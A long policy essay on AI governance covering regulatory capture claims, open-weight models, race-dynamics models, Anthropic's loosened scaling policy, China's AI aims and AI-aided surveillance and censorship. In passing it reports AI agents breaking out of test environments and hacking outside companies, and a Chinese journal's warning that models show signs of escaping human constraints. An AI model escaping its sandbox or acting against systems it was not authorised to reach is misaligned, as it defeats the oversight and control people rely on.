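Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. For more than a year, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of seeking it. In October 2025 he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks repeated the accusation when Amodei published his five principles for legislation in November 2026, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

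Safety rules can favor large companies even when everyone who supports the rules is sincere. Much of the cost of complying is fixed. Spending $5 million a year on lawyers, testers and paperwork would take 0.05 percent of revenue at a firm that brings in $10 billion, but half the revenue at one that brings in $10 million. Officials also depend on the leading companies for expertise, so they may turn those companies' own methods into the legal standard. A newcomer with a cheaper or safer method would then have to convince a regulator to accept it before offering it to customers.

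Sacks's most specific complaint is about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. It would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier AI. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His claim has some support. On the figures that Scher and colleagues use, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about four months. Those chips would cost around $31 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

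But the same trend gives a regulator some reason to keep the threshold where it is. As algorithms improve, 10²⁵ operations produce a more capable model each year, so a small company may eventually be able to build something as dangerous as today's frontier models. But if the aim is to watch the companies that push the frontier forward, a fixed threshold is a poor way to find them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. That would spare most start-ups and answer much of Sacks's complaint.

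An international agreement could further entrench the leading companies. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the owners of the best existing models could keep selling them while newcomers could not train better ones. A treaty is also harder to amend than a national law. The companies are unlikely to lobby for this, however, because they would lose the improved models that their investors are paying for.

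**Open models**

Open-weight models are the clearest alternative to dependence on a few companies. Users can study and adapt them, and the supplier can't later raise the price or cut anyone off. Open models also let small hospitals and security firms run capable AI on their own computers, without sending private data to a competitor or a foreign government. A rule requiring developers to control every use of their models would in effect ban open-weight models and benefit companies that sell access to closed ones. Some supporters of openness have a commercial interest too. Fist and colleagues mention a letter in favour of open models led by Nvidia, which sells the chips on which people run them.

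The main objection is that a developer can't take an open model back. Users can remove its safeguards, and a flaw found after release stays in every copy. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that holding a model back gains only a few months. But a few months can be valuable. In early December 2026, American security agencies and eight companies, including Apple, Google and Anthropic, urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in codebreaking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, argues that surprises of this kind could be terrifying if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. Kapoor and Narayanan also see some value in testing models before release to give defenders more time. A temporary delay of that sort would be compatible with open models.

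**Replies to the charge of capture**

The best reply to Sacks is that companies can also capture a government by persuading it to do nothing. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), by Fortune's AI editor, describes how industry figures did this in May. The industry also does not seem united behind Amodei. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for his proposals. A rule that only one leading company wants might still suit that company, but it is weaker evidence of capture than a bill the whole industry had agreed on. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), Timothy Noah advises regulating AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

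Sacks has described Amodei's approach as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. Fortune replied in August that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He would rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. The European Union already has a version of this in its strict liability rules, which spare victims from having to prove negligence and take effect on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

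The advantage of liability is that no official has to approve products in advance, so there is no approval process to capture. Liability works well for ordinary harms but badly for catastrophes. If a company worth $1 billion causes a $100 billion disaster, it can lose at most a hundredth of the cost, so it has too little reason to prevent one. Courts also act after the harm, and few could make a foreign military laboratory pay.

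### A world power with no outside

In *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that governments trying to prevent one disaster might cause another, a totalitarian world government that never falls. His argument does not depend on AI being safe or regulators being corrupt.

Caplan starts from the fact that totalitarian regimes have usually been short-lived. A dictator eventually dies, and his successors may not share his convictions. The regime could raise those successors in complete isolation, but it would then fall behind free countries in technology and wealth. To keep up, it has to let its future leaders see the outside world, and some of them lose faith in the system, as happened in Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet Union. A world government would have no richer or freer neighbours, so it could isolate its future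 leaders without falling behind. On Econlib (2005), Caplan concluded that the great political danger is "movement in the direction of world government", and that the great technological danger is anything that helps a totalitarian regime solve the problem of succession.

In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), Caplan guesses that there is a 5 percent chance of a world totalitarian government arising within the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand more. He also warns that people who look to world government for protection from global catastrophes could help bring about something worse. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people now escape bad governments by moving, which would be impossible if one government ruled everywhere.

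The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for strong controls in 2019. He compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most have been white or grey, meaning good or mixed. A black ball would be an invention that almost certainly devastates any civilisation that discovers it, unless its government is much stronger than ours. One example would be a way to make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains such a ball.

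In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom identifies two gaps that leave the world exposed. Governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing highly illegal acts, and the world can't reliably stop states from acting against the common interest when each gains by doing so. To close these gaps, he considers extremely effective preventive policing, which at its most extensive would mean watching everyone, and effective global governance. He also discusses restricting technology and reducing the number of people who would want to misuse it. According to The Next Web (2019), he does not claim the hypothesis is true, but thinks it "unreasonable" to be at all confident that it is false.

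*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that even a small chance of a black ball could then outweigh the benefits of both new technology and political liberty. A reader's comment on the essay replies that Bostrom analyses surveillance more than he recommends it. Very good vaccines or protective equipment, for example, might protect people from an engineered disease instead of surveillance. That brings Bostrom closer to Kapoor and Narayanan than he first appears, since a resilient society is less vulnerable, although inventions against which no defence exists are harder cases.

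If lasting tyranny and an AI catastrophe are equally bad, Caplan and Bostrom would have to settle whether a control body would lower the chance of catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of tyranny. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and the body would halve it. The body is then worth creating only if it adds less than 5 percentage points to the chance of lasting tyranny. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, with the same halving, the limit is half a point. Nobody can measure either danger well, and Caplan's 5 percent can't simply be used as the risk a control body would add, because it covers every route to world tyranny over a thousand years.

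**Watching chips or watching people**

The danger of tyranny depends heavily on what a control body would have to watch. As long as only a few companies can afford to build frontier AI, an agreement has to address Bostrom's second gap, the one between states, but barely the first. Inspectors can count chips and visit large data centres without intruding on most private individuals, and they might use devices that show what kind of work a data centre is doing without exposing its users' data. This kind of monitoring is much more like inspecting nuclear plants than the secret policing that Caplan fears.

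Enforcing the limit would become more intrusive the longer it lasted. As algorithms improved, inspectors would have to track smaller groups of chips and eventually single ones, which would take them into offices and homes. To enforce the draft treaty's ban on some research, officials would also have to monitor researchers and their ideas, as well as their equipment. A short pause on large training runs could do without this surveillance, but a halt lasting decades probably could not.

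The proposals also differ in how closely they resemble a world government. Plan A has no central authority. The draft treaty's council has no army, and either the United States or China can block it. The two countries would remain rivals in everything else, so each would still have the outside competitor that Caplan thinks keeps tyranny from lasting. But a country that left the treaty would have to give up its large chip clusters and could still face attack, so no country could really escape the treaty's controls on AI. An international monopoly on advanced AI comes closest to what Caplan describes, because the monopolist would hold a technology that no rival could match.

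### What national and European law can reach

Opponents of a world regulator can point to a growing body of AI law that needs no treaty. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) describes the European Union's new powers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) covers the New York and California laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the Illinois law.

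| Law | Start | Main provisions for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
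| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines reach $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to New York's, plus yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 |

New York's revenue threshold shows that legislators can spare start-ups, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. But New York's penalties are mild, since a first fine is less than 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for any company above the threshold. European fines can be at least fifteen times that share, and losing access to the European market would cost most companies far more.

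The state laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. They don't limit how capable a model may be or how fast a company may improve it. Congress could go further with the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026 that, according to Fist and colleagues, covers much more than public disclosure. The bill would have developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Internal use matters because a company can automate its research with a model that it never sells. Fist and colleagues also want Congress to give the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year, so that the government can understand the reports.

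European law may have the same gap. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that after the two companies' agents broke out of their test environments, some lawyers argued that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission cannot act while a company is still experimenting with a dangerous model in California, and must wait until the company sells it in Europe.

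Other limits are geographic, and better-drafted laws won't remove them. Neither the EU nor New York State can inspect a Chinese laboratory that sells nothing in its territory, and no regulator can recall an open model that people have already downloaded abroad. Regulators can't inspect other countries' secret military projects either. A government can still protect its citizens from many harms, for instance by strengthening its computer networks or compensating workers, but not from another country's loss of control over a very powerful system.

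A country that slows its own companies also risks falling behind if others don't follow. Fist and colleagues, who are wary of heavy regulation, accept that rules for American companies alone could put them at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. They want the government to invest now in ways for the two countries to check each other's use of AI chips, so that a limited agreement is possible if it ever becomes necessary. They write that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world are working on that problem.

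## Does rivalry between states make AI more dangerous?

People who call an AI race dangerous usually claim both that developers who fear being overtaken take fewer precautions and that the United States and China are racing towards the same goal. Either claim could be true without the other. If companies are taking fewer precautions but the Chinese government isn't racing, most of the pressure comes from competition between American companies, which Congress could regulate without a treaty.

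### How a race can erode safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could make developers careless. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams never finish, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

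A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, reflects how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, the teams are about equally capable, so skimping on precautions can easily decide the race.

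Suppose there are two teams, with µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both take complete precautions, each has a 50 percent chance of winning safely. If one team cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent, and its chance of winning safely is nine tenths of that, or about 54 percent. Both teams therefore have a reason to cut safety. They stop at 0.5, where each team's chance of winning safely has fallen to 25 percent and a further cut to 0.4 would lower it to 24 percent for the team that made it. At that point the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

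The general rule for teams that know nobody's capability comes from the same reasoning. A tiny cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one in n with n teams. The gain and the added risk balance when s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. Safety falls with more enmity, because losing is worse, and with more teams, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose from its own carelessness.

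The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Situation | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Surprisingly, teams take fewer precautions when they know their own capability. When each of two bitter rivals knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. A weak team with a capability of 0.2 therefore takes almost no precautions. If µ is 1, the strongest possible team has a capability of 1 and chooses a safety level of only 0.5, which is the level every team would have chosen without knowing its capability.

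When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. If it is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.2. At any higher level, the rival could overtake it and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. If e is 0.5, the rival minds losing less, and the leader can maintain a level of 0.4. This is why openness is safer than secrecy in the table's second row but not in its last.

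Adding teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only the weak teams gamble then, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field. In other cases, Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them. In reality there are more than two teams. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 projects aiming at human-level general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

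### What changes when luck matters

In this model the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A parameter called "decisiveness", m, sets how much a lead matters. A state that is 0.2 ahead in score wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 88 percent of the time if m is 10.

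A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a state's odds of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether states are better off knowing each other's capabilities. Rivals are calmed if they learn they are far apart and alarmed if they learn they are close. In the main example, where enmity is high, the calming effect is stronger when decisiveness (m) is below 6, and the alarm is stronger when it is above 6. Openness is therefore safer early in a new field, when nobody knows what will work, and secrecy may be safer near the end.

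AI developers publish test scores, so they know roughly how they compare, and the three leading American companies are nearly level. This is the most dangerous situation if winning the race brings a decisive advantage, but nobody knows whether it does. AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into a large one, while leads would stay small if rivals could easily copy each other's advances.

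The main historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed him and expected hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles as early as 1959, so the United States built fast to catch up. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the idea that a state acts dangerously when it wrongly thinks it is behind. But the idea also suggests that a state should relax when it learns it is far ahead, and the United States instead had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Another limit of the example is that the danger came from a nuclear build-up rather than careless engineering.

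The atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast their progress quite accurately, and were spending heavily and working in secret. They later went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller, one of the physicists, had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was very unlikely, but some stayed nervous until the test was over.

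Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which the loser can also cause a disaster. If both states' precautions count equally, bitter rivals who don't know either side's capability choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's precautions counted. They choose less because each bears the whole burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. AI looks more like this version, because the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside companies did so long before anyone had won.

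Anthropic's argument that a large American lead would make AI safer gets some support from a related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In that model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, a state that has fallen behind avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that earlier work found a wider gap more dangerous when rivals are very hostile, so a lead may work best against a rival that could tolerate losing.

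All these models assume that precautions slow developers down, so they can't be used as evidence for that claim. Some safety work helps a developer compete, since customers want AI that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data. The models also assume that every team knows how dangerous its own AI is, but a team that underestimated the danger would be careless even without a rival. They keep budgets fixed and don't let teams make agreements, which are the usual remedy. And nobody can measure µ, e or m for AI, so the percentages in the table aren't estimates of the real chance of a disaster. If the assumptions are roughly right, the models are useful for working out which changes would raise or lower the risk.

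### When competition has loosened safety commitments

The clearest real example is a promise that Anthropic withdrew. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

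Anthropic gave competition as a reason for narrowing its AI safety pledge. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

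Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still requires risk reports, provides for outside reviewers, and has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders nevertheless thought the company had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

This is good evidence that competition can weaken a promise, but weaker evidence that it made Anthropic's models more dangerous, since the company might never have needed to pause under the old policy. Anthropic described pressure from other developers, and its closest competitors are American.

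Governments are more likely to name China. On the day he took office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, later defended the decision by pointing to DeepSeek's new R1 model and arguing that Biden had hampered American companies without considering whether China would do the same. But DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked the order, so the model can hardly have been his original reason.

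On 21 May 2026, Trump called off the signing of another executive order about three hours before the ceremony. The order would have set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. According to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026), he explained that "We’re leading China, we’re leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

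Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the draft was about as mild as such an order could be. It stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning, reportedly to pass on industry fears that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory and give China the lead. Another source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". Concern about China may therefore have been the reason for Trump's decision, or a respectable way to explain a decision he would have made anyway. He did not hold out for long, and the White House released a version of the order on 2 June.

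American politicians and a trade association have used the same argument against new laws. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying in May 2025 that America should beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". The trade association called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws "important in the race against China".

Governments and companies have sometimes put safety ahead of competition, however. California, New York and Illinois passed safety laws for frontier developers. The US Commerce Department signed agreements in 2026 to test leading companies' models before release. At the time of the cancelled ceremony, Anthropic had still not released Mythos, a model that officials feared could threaten cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). Withholding a product costs a company money,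 but the company can still use it for its own research and so keep competing.

Anthropic delayed its own training and research in the autumn, which shows that a company can slow down while rivals are close behind. Armstrong and colleagues' model would also predict such delays from a leader, which can give up some of its lead for safety. A stronger test would be whether Anthropic keeps the delays after a rival overtakes it.

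### Is China racing to the same goal?

American companies usually aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, followed by superintelligence. China's official plans mostly have other goals. Its main blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with demographic problems, and it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which describes both documents, adds that China's main planning agency has compared AI to steam engines, electricity and the internet, which changed every industry but were not won by the country that got there first.

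Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk and governance, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke made a similar case in The Wire China in 2025. They found that most influential policy advisers in China doubted that AGI was imminent, and they saw no sign of a government crash programme like the Manhattan Project. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) likewise describes the two countries as following different paths.

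Chinese companies' ambitions go beyond their government's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer points out that these companies spend far less than Western laboratories, comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. But Zhipu's funding is a poor measure of Chinese investment as a whole, since Alibaba has announced more than $53 billion of investment and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a 1 trillion yuan plan by the Bank of China.

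Low spending may also reflect the shortage of chips. "Money has never been the problem for us", DeepSeek's chief executive has said, according to IT Brief New Zealand's report of a debate. If chips are the main limit, China's interest in applications and efficient models is partly a way of coping with American export controls, and it might pursue AGI harder if it had more chips.

Beijing's own restrictions on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips are some evidence that China is not sprinting to AGI, since a government in a sprint would have wanted every chip it could get. They are weaker evidence against long-term rivalry, because a government preparing for a longer contest might still restrict imports to build up its own chipmakers.

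Chinese officials have also become more open about the danger. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The journal's editors would be unlikely to print such a warning if the party's leadership dismissed the risk.

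But people who take the danger seriously may not hold back. Amodei takes it seriously too, and his company is among the leaders in AI development. In the two-state game with a shared danger, a government that fears disaster will still race if it expects its rival to race.

Laws would be firmer evidence. On 3 November the planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the government had been working on a general AI law since mid-2023, so the promise is not new. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping as saying in July that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo. Such speeches are weak evidence because any government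 can easily make them, especially one whose companies are behind and would gain from sharing.

### Who gains from talk of a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, thinks the story of a race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and three co-authors have traced how technology companies used this story, and the Transformer article draws on their work.

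In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million Defense Department deal, used a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that America must win "the AI War". OpenAI's recommendations for Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules.

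People who profit from a claim can still be right, and their interests here differ. Anthropic wants to deny China chips and Nvidia wants to sell them, yet both say their policy would help America win. Sacks has defined winning as the world using American technology, and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. The American government itself may therefore not have been racing to AGI very consistently. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about its decision to allow H200 sales.

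Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the research groups that the article credits with shaping Biden's chip policy.

On the other side, *AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, describes two barely controlled races, one between a few companies and the other between the superpowers. This description is fair if a race only requires each side to fear falling behind. Chinese models are months behind American ones, and neither government would be comfortable if the other's companies pulled far ahead. The evidence is much weaker for the claim that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world.

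The stronger claim could still become true if enough people believed it. The United States built missiles in response to a missile gap that did not exist. The China scholar Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the US government released its AI Action Plan, which begins by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

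### Evidence that would decide the matter

Records of how long companies test each model, how much computing power they give to safety research, and how often managers overrule their own testers would be better evidence of how carefully they work than their policies and speeches. The evaluators now starting to work inside Anthropic could collect such records. If a company shortened its testing whenever a competitor came close and lengthened it when the competitor fell behind, competition would be the likely cause. The comparison would have to cover short periods within the same company, because models are becoming more capable, and potentially more dangerous, whether or not anyone is racing.

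The effects of rivalry between states are hard to separate from those of rivalry between companies. One test would be whether American companies tested their models more carefully if China fell another year or two behind. If they didn't, they had mostly been racing one another, and a bigger lead over China would not fix the problem.

A serious Chinese attempt to reach superintelligence first would probably require the government to pool chips now spread across many companies. Transformer found no concerted move to do so. Other signs would be merged laboratories, an end to open releases of the best models, and tight control over leading researchers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that Beijing has told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, which may be an early sign or ordinary caution about spying.

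If China had more chips, whether made there or in America, it would be easier to tell whether it is unwilling to race or unable to. Companies that used the chips mainly to run applications would be acting much as the official plans suggest, while a rush into ever larger training runs would mean that the shortage had been holding them back. The promised AI law will also help to answer the question, particularly if it limits the most capable models even where that slows development, and if it applies to the state's own laboratories.

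## Does AI strengthen authoritarian rule, and can international rules restrain it?

Totalitarian misuse of AI would remain a danger even if the United States and China stopped racing, because a government can use AI against its own people without competing with anyone. AI could make dictatorships last longer by doing work that people might refuse to do.

### The people a ruler depends on

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 staff and roughly 189,000 informers, together about one for every 60 people in the country, but they did not save the government. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while thousands of armed police and soldiers stood ready, and the officials in charge let the marchers pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

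Authoritarian rulers depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. An informer can report nothing, a censor can let a joke through, a soldier can refuse to fire, and workers can hold a general strike. Each task that a ruler hands to obedient machines reduces the number of people whose cooperation he needs, and a strike loses force if AI can do the strikers' jobs. So far, AI has taken over some of these tasks much more fully than others.

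Facial recognition lets police find one person in more camera footage than officers could watch. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of Chinese police purchases, describes an August 2018 contract in which a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system covering at least 30 million people, in a province where the 2020 census counted about 32 million.

**Censorship.** In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors tolerated much criticism of the government but deleted posts that might bring people together to act. Lists of banned words often miss such posts because people invent code words, but censors can use language models to classify posts by their meaning.

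AI now does much of the online censorship in China, according to *The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025). Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship systems to smaller companies, which makes obeying the law cheaper for them. But Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still needed people for cultural and political judgement.

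The models also censor their own answers. Under a 2025 national standard, Chinese developers must drop any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal or undesirable". Ryan and colleagues showed several models 200 images likely to trigger censorship. On Alibaba's own cloud service, the company's Qwen model answered fewer than 30 percent of the prompts with politically sensitive images. On an American company's servers, it answered 98 percent in English, 80 percent in the simplified Chinese script used on the mainland, and 65 percent in the traditional script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Most of the censorship therefore came from filters around the model, but some seems to be in the model itself, and people who download it abroad would get that part too. On Alibaba's service, Qwen also refused 15 percent of images in a comparison group that consisted mostly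 of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches. This fits the older finding that censors worry most about people acting together.

The best-known attempt to predict disloyalty is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. It combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and flags people for officers to investigate. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's mobile app and found that it directed officers towards people who used too much electricity, avoided using their front door, or had any of 51 network tools on their phones, including WhatsApp. According to a police bulletin in the China Cables, documents that journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June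 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which the government called training centres, and detained another 706 on criminal charges.

Xinjiang is weak evidence that AI replaces people, though. Human Rights Watch found that the app relied on simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drove a car registered to someone else, and that officials collected much of the data by hand. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 advertised security jobs in the region in one year. The platform made a huge police force more thorough, and it didn't need to be accurate because false alarms had almost no consequences for the police.

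Language models could make such systems less crude. The Chinese government is developing tools to analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean across text, video and audio, and has begun testing some of them. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle these languages too poorly for this work because their markets are small, so the state is paying for better models.

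Rulers still need people most for enforcement, because officers make the arrests and guard the prisons. But China is encouraging courts to use AI to recommend judgments and sentences, which could make convictions harder to appeal if nobody can explain the recommendation. Yeung reports in *China’s censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems* that some prisons use AI to monitor inmates' moods. Much of this evidence comes from procurement documents and company filings, which show what officials want to buy more clearly than how well it works. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against dictatorships, paid for the Australian report.

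### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

Beraja and colleagues offer the best statistical evidence. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts, from which they identified 28,023 between security agencies and facial recognition companies.

When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and the surrounding countryside) rose by one standard deviation, local police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been responding to it.

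Measuring whether the purchases worked is harder. Police buy the technology where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. To avoid this problem, the study uses the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. It compares how much unrest the same favourable weather produced in places with more and less facial recognition.

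In a prefecture with an average amount of facial recognition, a one standard deviation improvement in the weather for protest came with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. With one standard deviation more facial recognition, the increase in unrest was about a quarter smaller, at 0.69. A similar increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut the effect of the weather by more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought also made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run or modern local governments.

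The study also has direct evidence that AI replaces people. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

The estimate of a one-quarter reduction is not very precise. It passes the usual test of statistical significance only in the two versions of the analysis that adjust for population, and a looser test in the other two. Purchases of facial recognition, unlike the weather, aren't random, so a police force that bought more might also have become harsher in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked several such explanations, including past unrest and police hiring, and found that none accounted for the result. Their main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which include almost 40 percent of Xinjiang's contracts. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political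 stability.

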